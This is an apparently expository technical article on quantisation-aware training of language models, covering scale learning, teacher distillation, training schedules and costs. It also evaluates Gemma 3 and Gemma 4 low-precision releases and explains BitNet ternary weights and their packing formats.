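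The latent weights don't have to remain a good model themselves. Xu and colleagues, a group that includes all three of these researchers, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with weights limited to −1, 0 and +1 times a scale. The loss of the latent weights rose substantially during training, while that of the rounded model stayed much lower. This makes more sense if a latent weight mainly records how far the gradients have moved a weight towards the next boundary than if QAT works by finding good latent weights. The group therefore tried a method without latent weights, which stores only the integers and randomly moves each one to a neighbouring value, with a higher probability where the gradient is larger. On Llama 3.2 3B it roughly matched ordinary QAT at 4 and 8 bits, and it cut peak training memory by up to 26%.

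### Training the scales

The scale stayed at 0.1 throughout the example, but many QAT methods train it along with the weights. The idea comes from *Learned Step Size Quantization* (LSQ), a 2019 paper by Esser and colleagues. Applying the straight-through rule to the rounding formula shows how much a rounded weight changes when its scale rises:

inside the grid: round(w ÷ s) − w ÷ s

beyond the end of the grid: n or p

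The program multiplies each of these numbers by the gradient for the rounded weight and adds up the results for the group. With a scale of 0.1 at 4 bits, a weight of 0.95 is beyond the end of the grid and becomes 0.7. Its number is 7, so raising the scale to 0.11 would raise the rounded weight to 0.77. For a weight of 0.23, the number is 2 − 2.3 = −0.3. An outlier can therefore still raise the scale for the other weights in its group but, unlike in plain rounding, only to the extent that this lowers the loss.

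*A Continuous Relaxation of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), by Bhardwaj, Almousa and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, reports that LSQ works well at 4 bits but much less well at 2. LSQ's 2-bit grid, the usual −2 to 1, has only one positive value. *ParetoQ* (2025) replaced it with the balanced grid −3, −1, 1 and 3. Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, RelaxQAT, adds a gradual change of precision during training, from 4 bits down to 2, back up to 4 and down again. This is meant to free weights stuck where small changes make no difference to the loss. At fractional bit widths, the outermost grid values move inwards smoothly instead of vanishing one by one. On five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on language tasks was up to 7.7% better than with earlier QAT methods.

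Counathe and colleagues calculate the scale anew at every step instead of training it. Their method, QUASAR, tries fifteen ranges for each group, from 30% to 100% of the distance between its smallest and largest weights. For each range it computes the scale and offset that minimise

error = sum of h × (rounded weight − latent weight)²

and then keeps the best result. Here h is a running average of the weight's squared gradient, an estimate of how much errors in that weight affect the loss. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores this average anyway, so it takes up no extra memory. At 2 bits, average accuracy was up to 13.3 points higher than with the best competing QAT method.

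### Imitating the unrounded model

In ordinary training the text supplies one correct next token at each position. Most recent QAT methods instead use the unrounded model as a teacher. Both versions read the same text, and training brings the rounded model's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This is a form of distillation, and the loss it minimises is called the KL divergence. At each position it is

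loss = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the rounded model's. If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rounded model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Training the rounded model to match the unrounded model's predictions suits the purpose of QAT, which is to preserve what the model can already do. It also gives the rounded model a target for every token in the vocabulary, including the wrong ones, and doesn't require the original training data. LLM-QAT, which brought QAT to large language models in 2023, generated training text with the model itself and rounded the activations and the KV cache as well as the weights. Xu and colleagues likewise train QATFactory models on answers generated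 by the unrounded model.

For Gemma 3, Google used the unrounded model as the teacher. Yvinec and Culliton report that about 5,000 steps of QAT with the teacher's probabilities as targets reduced the increase in perplexity from rounding to the Q4_0 format by 54%. The QATFactory results are similar, and they cover models with 8 to 230 billion parameters and include Q4_K, the 4-bit K-quant format in llama.cpp.

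| Model | Format | Unrounded | Rounded after training | QAT with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Q4_K | 63.4 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Q4_K | 69.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | NVFP4 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | NVFP4 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (230B) | NVFP4 | 66.9 (8-bit) | 66.6 | 69.1 |

Each score is an average over two to eight benchmarks, which differ between rows. In the first four rows, QAT recovered between 46% and 58% of the points lost to rounding. In the last row, the trained 4-bit model scored 2.2 points higher than the model it was learning to imitate, which is a sign of noise in the scores. The Q4_K rows probably overstate what a home user would gain, because the comparison is with llama.cpp's default rounding, which should lose more than rounding with an importance matrix.

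The largest gain was in coding. Qwen3.5 9B scored 82.3% on LiveCodeBench before rounding. In NVFP4, it scored 66.0% after GPTQ and 83.0% after QAT.

Training with an exact simulation of the final format doesn't always give the best results. NVFP4 rounds both weights and activations when the model runs. Simulating both in training gave Qwen3.5 9B the same average score as simulating only the weights, and gave a Llama model a slightly lower one. With MXFP4, a coarser format that also rounds both, simulating both raised the average from 57.8% to 66.0%. Rounding activations during training helps the model adapt to the errors that rounding will cause when it runs, but it also introduces those errors into the gradients. Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the benefit outweighs the added gradient noise only when the rounding errors are large.

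### When to start rounding

A developer can simulate rounding from the first training step, as Microsoft does with its BitNet models, but heavily trained models are still harder to round. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) describes models with 74 to 595 million parameters, trained from the start with 4-bit weights and activations on 10 to 100 billion tokens. The extra loss compared with unrounded training grew with the number of tokens.

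Training normally first and switching to QAT later usually works better. The gradients are more accurate in the first phase, and the second adapts the weights to the grid. *ParetoQ* tested the split with a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, giving QAT anything from none of them to all of them, and found that about 10% was best. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, found that the best share is not fixed. At Apple they ran 757 QAT experiments at 1 to 6 bits, and the share that gave the lowest loss rose with the number of training tokens per byte of the rounded model:

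S = training tokens ÷ (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8)

best share for QAT ≈ e^(−6.73 ÷ ln S)

A model with 1 billion parameters takes up 0.5 GB at 4 bits. If it trains on 20 billion tokens, S is 40 and the formula gives QAT 16% of the budget. For 1 trillion tokens it gives 41%, and for 10 trillion, which is closer to what developers now use for small models, 51%. These figures are rough, since the formula misses the best measured share by 9 percentage points on average. The choice of share matters most at very low precision. At 1 bit, a developer who always gave QAT 10% of the budget could need twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, while at 6 bits the waste was relatively small.

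Google's 5,000 steps were surely far less than half of Gemma 3's training. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Dremov and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary text without a teacher and measured how well they predicted it. A fully trained teacher may make a short final phase much more effective, but nobody seems to have measured the best split when there is one.

Dremov and colleagues also suggest overlapping full-precision training and QAT. Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of full-precision training, which makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, then raise it again to start QAT. Rounding wipes out many of those adjustments. Starting QAT while the learning rate is still high, and lowering it only once, saved the equivalent of 2% to 14% of the training tokens at 4 bits. This agrees with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finding that a model becomes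 fragile mostly when the learning rate drops.

Rounding can also start during reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the correct ones. Writing the answers takes most of the time, and a chip that supports NVFP4 can do it faster in that format. QAT rarely makes training faster, but in the QATFactory test with Qwen3 8B it cut each step from 41.8 seconds to 34.0. The final model averaged 50.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.1% for a model rounded after normal reinforcement learning and 52.1% for one that was never rounded.

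### What it costs

Simulated rounding adds little computation when each training step processes enough text, because the work of rounding depends on the number of weights, while the rest of the step also grows with the amount of text. Most of the computation in QAT is the training itself, which runs the model forwards and backwards over a great deal of text. Training with a teacher also requires running the unrounded model.

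Quantisation-aware training also takes a lot of memory. Xu and colleagues measured 167 GiB for Qwen3.5 9B, which needs under 10 GB in a 4-bit format. The teacher took 17 GiB, the 32-bit latent weights 26 GiB, the gradients another 26 GiB, and Adam's running averages 52 GiB. Most of the rest went on activations, which the program keeps for the backward pass.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product the program adds to them before rounding:

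rounded weights = round(original weights + B × A)

The teacher and the rounded model can then share one copy of the original weights, and only the matrices B and A need gradients and running averages. Memory use fell to 57 GiB, still more than twice what an RTX 3090 has. The average score was 67.8%, compared with 68.9% for full QAT and 65.4% for rounding alone. Using larger matrices did not improve the score.

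EfficientQAT, an earlier approach, first trains one block of layers at a time, so it never has to hold the training state for the whole model. It then trains only the scales across all the layers together.

The compute needed for training depends heavily on the bit width. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about 370 GPU-hours, or nearly two days on eight H100s, to train the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 2 bits on 10 billion tokens. For 4 bits, QUASAR used only about 600 million tokens. If GPU time grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, training a 4-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take around 150 GPU-hours, plus the time for the teacher.

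Post-training methods need far less data and compute. Wang and colleagues at Intel object that QAT for ternary weights takes between 10 and 300 billion tokens, which makes it impractical for most people and for the largest models. Their post-training method, CAT-Q, uses 512 samples, or about a million tokens. Converting a model with up to 235 billion parameters took at most 60 hours on eight A100s, or 480 GPU-hours, which is not much more than QAT takes for a model nearly 400 times smaller. They also claim a 100,000-fold saving in tokens over BitNet, but that comparison is unfair because BitNet also used its 100 billion tokens to teach the model language. Tequila, a QAT method that starts from a finished model, needs 10 billion, so a saving of about 10,000-fold is more realistic.

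The usual reply is that only one group has to do QAT for a given model. After Google published its QAT version of Gemma 3, anyone could download it, and it cost no more to run than any other 4-bit version. The group doesn't have to be the model's developer. Counathe and colleagues, at Cornell and the hosting company Together AI, made their own 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B. It scored 1.8 points higher on average than Google's QAT version, and its probabilities were closer to those of the unrounded model, with a KL divergence 66% lower.

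This reply is convincing for popular models in popular formats, but less so if you need a format that nobody has trained for, such as a 3-bit version that fits a smaller card. QAT adapts the weights to a particular grid, and they may not suit another.

### QAT when fine-tuning a model

Someone fine-tuning a model on their own data is already paying for training, so simulating the rounding at the same time adds little cost. TorchAO, a free PyTorch library, does this through the popular fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl. The user picks the final format before training starts, and the library inserts the rounding. PyTorch reports that combining QAT with LoRA made QAT 1.89 times as fast and reduced its memory use by 36%.

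Its results for 4-bit weights with Unsloth are below. The losses are relative to the fine-tuned model before rounding.

| Model | Test | Points lost without QAT | Points recovered by QAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU-Pro | 2.0 | 0.7 |

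QAT recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss, similar to the results with a teacher. But PyTorch reports only one or two tests per model and may have picked favourable ones. With Axolotl and the NVFP4 format, QAT recovered at most 63% of the loss for Gemma 3 12B and 72% for Gemma 3 27B, or about 3.2 and 2.3 points.

TorchAO also has an experimental method for lower precision, PARQ, which does the rounding inside the training algorithm. PyTorch used it to make a 3-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with one scale for each row of weights. On an iPhone 15 Pro, this version generated 22 tokens per second, compared with 14 for a 4-bit version rounded after training, and was about as accurate on reasoning tests. Its file was 1.53 GB instead of 2.78 GB, but only about a third of that saving came from going from 4 bits to 3. A 4-bit QAT version took up 1.93 GB because it stored fewer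 scales and a smaller vocabulary table. That version also scored nearly 17% higher than the ordinary 4-bit one on school maths, but PyTorch had fine-tuned it on school maths problems, so the gain can't all be due to QAT.

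## How much quality have released low-precision models kept?

Developers who publish a 4-bit model usually claim that it is nearly as good as the original. Checking this requires comparing it with the 16-bit version, which shows how much quality was lost to rounding. Comparing it with a 4-bit version made without QAT then shows whether QAT was worth doing. Google's Gemma models have the most evidence from both comparisons, because Google publishes 16-bit and QAT versions and anyone can make 4-bit versions without QAT.

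### Gemma 3 and the 54% figure

Google released QAT versions of all four Gemma 3 sizes in April 2025. The two smallest take up very little memory: the 4-billion-parameter model shrinks from 8 GB to 2.6 GB, and the 1-billion-parameter model from 2 GB to 0.5 GB. Google's evidence for their quality is that QAT cut the rise in perplexity from Q4_0 rounding by 54%. Perplexity, roughly how many tokens the model is guessing among, is

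perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Yvinec and Culliton don't give the perplexities behind the percentage or the model size it applies to. If plain rounding raised perplexity from 10 to 11, the QAT version would be at 10.46, and few users would notice the loss in either version. If rounding raised it from 10 to 15, the QAT version would be at 12.3, which is still a serious loss.

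The blogger 3h4x points out in *Gemma 4 QAT vs non-QAT* (2026) that the 54% is relative to plain rounding. A K-quant made with an importance matrix loses less quality than plain rounding does. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, most of them easy, so it can hide the failures in long reasoning and tool use described earlier. Google's announcement includes a chart of human preference ratings, but it compares all the models at 16 bits, so it doesn't show how people would rate the QAT versions.

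### Gemma 4 and its mobile format

In June 2026 Google released QAT versions of all five Gemma 4 sizes in Q4_0, and added a special mobile format for the two smallest, E2B and E4B. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind gives these memory figures for text in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | 16 bits | QAT version | Format | KV cache for 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB | mobile | 0.05 GB |
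| E4B | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB | mobile | 0.14 GB |
| 12B | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB | Q4_0 | 0.28 GB |
| 26B-A4B | 52.0 GB | 16.2 GB | Q4_0 | 0.28 GB |
| 31B | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB | Q4_0 | 1.10 GB |

The largest model therefore fits on a 24 GB card with a fairly long conversation.

Google designed the mobile format for phone chips, and its *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes the format's four main features. The first is static activations. The format stores activations as 8-bit integers, which need a scale just as weights do. Programs normally calculate that scale while the model runs, but QAT fixes it in advance, so the phone has less to compute.

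The mobile format uses a single scale for each channel of weights, instead of one for every 32 weights as in Q4_0. Mobile chips can run this layout directly, but it hurts quality. The 2-bit Llama 3 models that predicted text worse than random guessing also had one scale per channel, so the mobile format probably needs QAT to work at all.

Third, Google stores the parts of the model that generate tokens in 2 bits and keeps what it calls the "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. Finally, it compresses the vocabulary tables and the KV cache. The weights in the table above average about 2.8 bits each for E2B and 4.0 for E4B, based on the Gemma Team's parameter counts.

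The figure of less than 1 GB for E2B leaves out the per-layer embeddings, which make up almost half of the model's parameters. They are a lookup table of 2.3 billion numbers that gives each of the model's 35 layers its own 256 numbers for every token. The model therefore reads only 8,960 numbers per token, or about 18 KB at 16 bits. Storage is fast enough for that, as with Qwen 4's table.

Google claims that its QAT models perform "nearly identically to their high-precision baselines", and the Gemma Team claims a "minimal impact on quality". Neither gives a score for a QAT text model next to its 16-bit original. The Gemma Team reports that the compressed audio part of E2B and E4B shrank from 390 MB to 87 MB while translation improved by 10 to 12%. These comparisons are with Gemma 3n, the previous generation, so they don't separate the effect of rounding from that of a better model.

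### What outside tests found for the smallest models

Liu, Luo and colleagues studied ways to shrink the per-layer embeddings in *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026), and also reported scores for Google's own 16-bit E2B and the 4-bit QAT version that Google makes for servers. The server version keeps the activations and the lookup table at 16 bits.

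| Test | 16 bits | 4-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| InfographicVQA (questions about images) | 63.1 | 56.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge questions) | 71.5 | 68.1 |
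| Average | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The QAT model's average score was 4.5 points lower than the 16-bit model's, and more than half of that loss came from AIME. The 16-bit model got 51 of 120 AIME answers right and the QAT model got 30, a loss of 17.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems, which each model tried four times, so the true loss could be a good deal smaller or larger. Without AIME, the average loss is 2.4 points.

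Google reports that E2B scores 37.5% on AIME and 43.4% on GPQA Diamond. Both figures are closer to the 16-bit scores that Liu and colleagues measured than to their 4-bit scores. The 4-bit model will therefore probably score somewhat lower than Google's published figures, mainly on hard maths.

Counathe and colleagues, whose own QAT method beat Google's on E4B, also compared Google's QAT files with ordinary ones in llama.cpp's Q4_0 format. They tested E4B on two sets of benchmarks, one made up of hard reasoning, coding and long-document tasks.

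| Model and tests | 16 bits | Plain rounding | Importance matrix | Google's QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, ten hard or long tasks | 38.1 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| E4B, eight other benchmarks | 56.9 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 54.1 |
| 12B, seven benchmarks | 60.3 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 59.1 |

QAT beat plain rounding every time, recovering 47% to 81% of the points that rounding lost, in line with Google's 54% for perplexity. The importance matrix, which needs no training, did almost as well as QAT on E4B and slightly better on the second set of tests. On 12B, QAT was clearly ahead, by 2.7 points. Counathe and colleagues had an interest in their own method looking good, but not in whether QAT or the importance matrix ranked higher.

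Some individual tests show large differences that don't appear in the averages. On LongProc, which tests whether a model can follow a procedure through a long answer, E4B scored 56.7 at 16 bits, 57.8 with QAT and 46.2 with the importance matrix. On AIME 2025, QAT did worst, scoring 35.9 compared with 40.9 at 16 bits and 40.1 with the importance matrix. A user who mostly wants long structured output therefore has good reason to pick the QAT file, but one who mostly wants maths may not.

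### Losing quality in the conversion

Converting a QAT model to another program's format can undo some of QAT's gains. If the converter chooses its own scales, it rounds the weights to different values from those used in training, even though both formats use 4 bits and groups of 32 weights.

Unsloth found that a straightforward conversion of Google's QAT weights for Gemma 4 26B-A4B to llama.cpp's Q4_0 had a top-1 accuracy of 70.2%, while its own conversion reached 85.6%. Top-1 accuracy here is presumably the share of positions where the converted model ranks the same token first as the QAT model does. Unsloth was promoting its own files, but Counathe and colleagues' results for E4B give some support to the claim that its conversion is better. Unsloth's conversion averaged 55.2 on the second set of tests, compared with 54.1 for Google's llama.cpp file, and its probabilities were closer to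 those of the 16-bit model.

Models lose more quality when they are compressed below the precision they were trained for. TheStageAI, a model-compression company, built two small versions of E4B from Google's QAT weights, according to its model card for *gemma-4-E4B-it-qat*. The 16-bit model scored 70.5% on MMLU-Pro, the version with 4-bit weights in its main layers scored 67.5%, and the version with 3-bit weights scored 63.7%. Some of this loss comes from the lookup table, which both versions also compress heavily. TheStageAI found that, at the same file size, starting from the QAT weights brought the probabilities closer to the 16-bit model's than starting from the original weights did, so the training helps a little even with a format it was not meant for.

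### Choosing between 4-bit files for larger models

The fairest comparison for a QAT file is a good K-quant, which is slightly larger. On a Mac, 3h4x compared Google's 7.2 GB QAT file for Gemma 4 12B with the 7.6 GB Q4_K_M file. Both scored 4.5 out of 6 on a small set of tasks, such as writing code and producing strictly formatted data. Six tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few points, as 3h4x acknowledges.

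The QAT file was 27% faster than the K-quant on average, at 39.4 tokens per second against 30.9. To find out why, 3h4x tested a third file, in Q4_0 but without QAT. On a counting prompt, it generated 38.4 tokens per second, compared with 42.9 for the QAT file and 33.2 for the K-quant. So just over half of the gain on that prompt came from the simpler Q4_0 format. The rest probably came from differences in how the two Q4_0 files stored some parts of the model.

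Taiko Toeda ran a larger but narrower test on a gaming card and described it in a post on Google's developer forum. The model had to make decisions such as whether a question needed checking before it answered. The test's 500 items came from only 100 questions, each worded five ways. The 12B model chose correctly 74.8% of the time with QAT and 76.0% with Q4_K_M, a gap that could easily be chance.

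Toeda also found that, with randomness switched off, the two versions of a model gave identical text for only 23 to 32% of the items, while repeated runs of the same file always matched. Two files with nearly equal scores can therefore respond differently to most questions, and someone who has tuned prompts for one should test them again after switching to the other.

The evidence for the 31B model is mostly about ordinary 4-bit versions, and it is favourable. *OSFP4* (2026) includes tests of a version that the software company Red Hat published in NVFP4. It averaged 74.9 over eight benchmark scores, compared with 75.2 at 16 bits. Such a small loss leaves little for QAT to recover.

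But these were mostly short tests. The 31B model named nonexistent tools about twice as often after AWQ rounding, and nobody seems to have checked whether Google's QAT version avoids this. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* covers 53 llama.cpp files of the model from four publishers, but none of Google's QAT files. The outside tests of Google's QAT files described here all use its 4-bit formats, so the only evidence for the quality of the 2-bit layers in the mobile format comes from Google.

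The QAT file is a sensible default for someone who wants Gemma 4 in Q4_0, especially the 12B model. It is faster than a good K-quant that is about 5% larger, but may be no more accurate.

### Models released only in 4 bits

Some developers publish no 16-bit version. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight mixture-of-experts models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's model card, the company simulated rounding during the last phase of training and stored the experts' weights in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each. The experts hold over 90% of the parameters, so the larger model fits on one data-centre card with 80 GB of memory and the smaller one runs in 16 GB.

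Moonshot AI did much the same in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. It applied QAT to the experts in the final phase of training and published their weights as 4-bit integers.

No one outside these companies can measure how much quality the models lost to rounding, because there is no public 16-bit version to compare with. But both companies ran their published benchmarks on the 4-bit models, so the scores apply to the files people download. For someone deciding whether to use one of these models, that is better evidence than Google gives for Gemma 4.

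Kimi K2 Thinking takes up around 600 GB even at 4-bit precision, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Moonshot intended it to run on its own servers, and reported that 4-bit weights roughly doubled generation speed. Low precision therefore helps server operators as well as home users. Google also publishes 4-bit QAT files for servers that handle many users at once.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show why a provider can gain more from compression than a single user can. They compressed E2B's lookup table about a hundredfold, which cut the weights from 9.9 to 5.6 GiB, and ran the model on a graphics card limited to 12 GiB of memory. A single request with a 32,000-token prompt took 10.8 seconds with either table. Sixteen such requests at once took 111 seconds with the original table and 53 with the compressed one, because the freed memory could hold the KV caches of more conversations.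 Across seven benchmarks, the compression kept about 98% of the 16-bit E4B model's performance but only 89% of E2B's, so here too the smaller model lost more.

Apple used QAT to store the weights of the 2025 version of its iPhone language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, in about 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 GB in total. Apple reported only small changes in benchmark scores compared with the uncompressed model, but this is again the developer's own comparison.

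## How can a model compute with weights of only −1, 0 and +1?

A ternary weight can take only three values, −1, 0 and +1, compared with sixteen for a 4-bit weight. Each ternary weight is multiplied by a scale that it shares with many other weights. Rounding an already trained model this coarsely severely damages it unless the method is very careful. BitNet, a design by researchers at Microsoft, instead rounds the weights from the first step of training. The original BitNet allowed only −1 and +1. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the zero and called the result BitNet b1.58, because a choice among three values takes about 1.58 bits.

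### Inside a BitNet layer

BitNet rounds both the weights and the activations before a layer multiplies them. The weights of a layer form several large matrices, and for each matrix the calculation is:

scale = average size of all the weights in the matrix, ignoring their signs

ternary weight = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1

The six weights from the earlier rounding example (0.23, −0.80, 0.07, 0.41, −0.36 and 0.58) have an average size of 0.408, ignoring sign. Any weight with a size below half of that, or 0.204, becomes 0, so the six become +1, −1, 0, +1, −1 and +1. The average error is 0.14, or 35% of the average size, compared with 19% at 2 bits and 5% at 4 bits.

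One very large weight barely changes an average over millions of weights, so outliers do less harm than in the formats described earlier, and BitNet can use a single scale for each matrix.

Activations use 8 bits. For each token, the program multiplies the activations by a scale that turns the largest into 127, then rounds the others to whole numbers. BitNet also adds normalisation steps, which bring the activations back to a standard size and make training more stable. The vocabulary table, which holds a list of numbers for every token, stays at 16 bits.

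BitNet trains its latent weights with the straight-through estimator, like other QAT methods. In the example, the latent weight of 0.23 has to fall by only about 0.03 to switch from +1 to 0, while the one at −0.80 would have to rise by 0.6 to switch from −1 to 0. Developers usually leave the latent weights out of the files people run. OpenBMB offers the latent weights of one of its ternary models as a separate download, *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, for people who want to continue training it.

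Ternary models seem to need their own training schedule. Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spectra* on a 1.1-billion-parameter model from TriLM, their ternary family. They sharply lowered the learning rate halfway through training and switched off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at the two-thirds point. Of four runs, the one with both changes ended with the lowest loss. Microsoft used a similar schedule for a later model, BitNet b1.58 2B4T.

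### Additions instead of multiplications

Suppose the six weights multiply activations of 0.90, 0.30, 1.27, −0.50, −0.80 and 0.20. The largest is 1.27, so the activation scale is 0.01.

| Activation | As an 8-bit integer | Ternary weight | Operation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | +1 | add 90 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 30 | −1 | subtract 30 | 60 |
| 1.27 | 127 | 0 | skip | 60 |
| −0.50 | −50 | +1 | add −50 | 10 |
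| −0.80 | −80 | −1 | subtract −80 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 20 | +1 | add 20 | 110 |

The program multiplies only at the end, to restore the two scales: 110 × 0.408 × 0.01 = 0.45. The unrounded weights would have given 0.25, so rounding a finished model this way would cause a bad error. A model trained with rounded weights doesn't need to match the unrounded result, because training has adjusted its weights to make the rounded sums useful.

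*Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) gives the example of a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, which normally takes 16.8 million multiplications per token. With ternary weights and one scale, it takes 8,192, one for each output.

Programs rarely add and skip one weight at a time, because processors work on many numbers at once. One alternative is a lookup table. *Ternix* (2026), a system for running ternary models on ordinary processors, splits the activations into groups of three. Three ternary weights have 27 possible combinations, so it computes all 27 possible sums for each group in advance. For the first three activations above, the entry for the weights +1, −1, 0 is 90 − 30 = 60. The program then only has to look up one entry for each group of three weights, and it can reuse each table for all the outputs of the matrix.

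The other approach, used in Intel's fast programs, unpacks the weights into ordinary numbers and multiplies them using the processor's normal multiply-and-add instructions, which process dozens of weights at a time. On current hardware, then, ternary weights help mostly because the processor reads less data from memory. The simpler arithmetic would matter more on chips with dedicated ternary circuits.

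### Packing the weights

Three equally likely values need at least log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits each. The simplest format gives each weight 2 bits and wastes one of the four codes. Five weights have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit into the 256 values of a byte, at 1.6 bits each. For the first five weights in the example, the program adds 1 to each to get 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and reads these as a number in base three:

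2 × 81 + 0 × 27 + 1 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 0 = 177

In practice, programs store weights in blocks of 128, which isn't a multiple of five, so a block takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. Many models also store a 16-bit scale for each block, which brings the total to 1.75 bits.

Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, found a way to use the fact that zeros are more common than either of the other values. Their format, which Intel published in September 2026 and calls BITCOS, spends one bit on every weight to record whether it is zero, and one further bit on the sign of each non-zero weight. If a share z of the weights is zero, the cost is

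bits per weight = 1 + (1 − z) = 2 − z

The six example weights have one zero, so they take 6 + 5 = 11 bits, or 1.83 each. BITCOS is smaller than the 1.625-bit format when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero. Georganas and colleagues found that 29.7% to 51.5% of the weights were zero in the 29 ternary models they examined. BITCOS was smaller for 26 of those models, and it took 1.485 bits per weight, not counting scales, for the model with the highest share of zeros.

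That is below 1.585 because the three values aren't equally likely. If +1 and −1 are equally common, the smallest possible average is

minimum bits = −z × log2(z) − (1 − z) × log2(1 − z) + (1 − z)

In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, 42% of the weights are zero. At that share, the minimum is 1.56 bits per weight and BITCOS uses 1.58, so more efficient packing could save very little. At 50% zeros, the two are equal.

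The format's effect on speed depends on the processor. Intel ran seven ternary models, one request at a time, with BITCOS and with its own fastest 2-bit format.

| Processor | Speed with BITCOS relative to 2 bits |
|---|---|
| 64-core server processor | 1.10 to 1.18 times |
| 24-core desktop processor | 1.02 to 1.15 times |
| Graphics chip built into a laptop processor | 1.09 to 1.22 times |
| Separate graphics card | 1.02 to 1.27 times |
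| 8-core laptop processor | slower for every model |

The laptop result follows from a simple model of one processor core:

time per 32 weights = the larger of (bytes ÷ bandwidth per core) and (cycles to unpack and multiply)

With 40% zeros, 32 weights and their share of the scales take 6.9 bytes. The desktop and laptop processors have the same types of core, and a fast core needs about 5 cycles to unpack and multiply the 32 weights. On the desktop, 24 cores share the memory and reading the weights takes about 9 cycles, so a smaller format saves time. On the laptop, only 8 cores share a slightly faster memory, and reading takes about 2 cycles. Unpacking and multiplying already take longer than reading there, so a smaller format, which is more complicated to unpack, only slows the core down.

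The quality of the software can matter more than the format. Intel's program, which stores each weight in 2 bits, reads more data than the code in a version of llama.cpp that packs five weights into each byte, yet it ran up to 1.78 times as fast. Intel ran these tests on its own hardware, and the gains may differ on other chips.

### How good is BitNet b1.58 2B4T?

In April 2025, Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with 2 billion parameters trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. Ma and colleagues compared it with five small 16-bit models on 16 benchmarks. Only Qwen2.5 1.5B had a higher average than BitNet, and the other four averaged between 42 and 49.

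| | BitNet 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, without the vocabulary table | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Time per token on a laptop processor | 29 ms | 65 ms |
| Estimated energy | 0.028 J | 0.347 J |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 71.9 | 62.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 53.2 | 60.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 43.4 | 53.0 |
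| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 38.4 | 50.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 54.19 | 55.23 |

BitNet's average is only about one point below Qwen's reported average, though Qwen's individual scores average 55.44. But BitNet scores much lower on competition maths and code. Still, Qwen trained on 18 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as BitNet, so BitNet's result is impressive for a model whose weights take only three values.

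The memory comparison is less fair, because almost nobody runs a small model at home at 16 bits. 4-bit versions of Qwen take 0.7 GB, which cuts BitNet's memory advantage from 6.5 times to less than 2. Counting the vocabulary tables reduces it further. BitNet's table has 2,560 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens and takes 0.66 GB at 16 bits, more than all the ternary weights. Qwen's table takes 0.47 GB. With the tables included, BitNet needs about 1.1 GB and 4-bit Qwen about 1.2 GB. Compressing the tables would reduce both totals.

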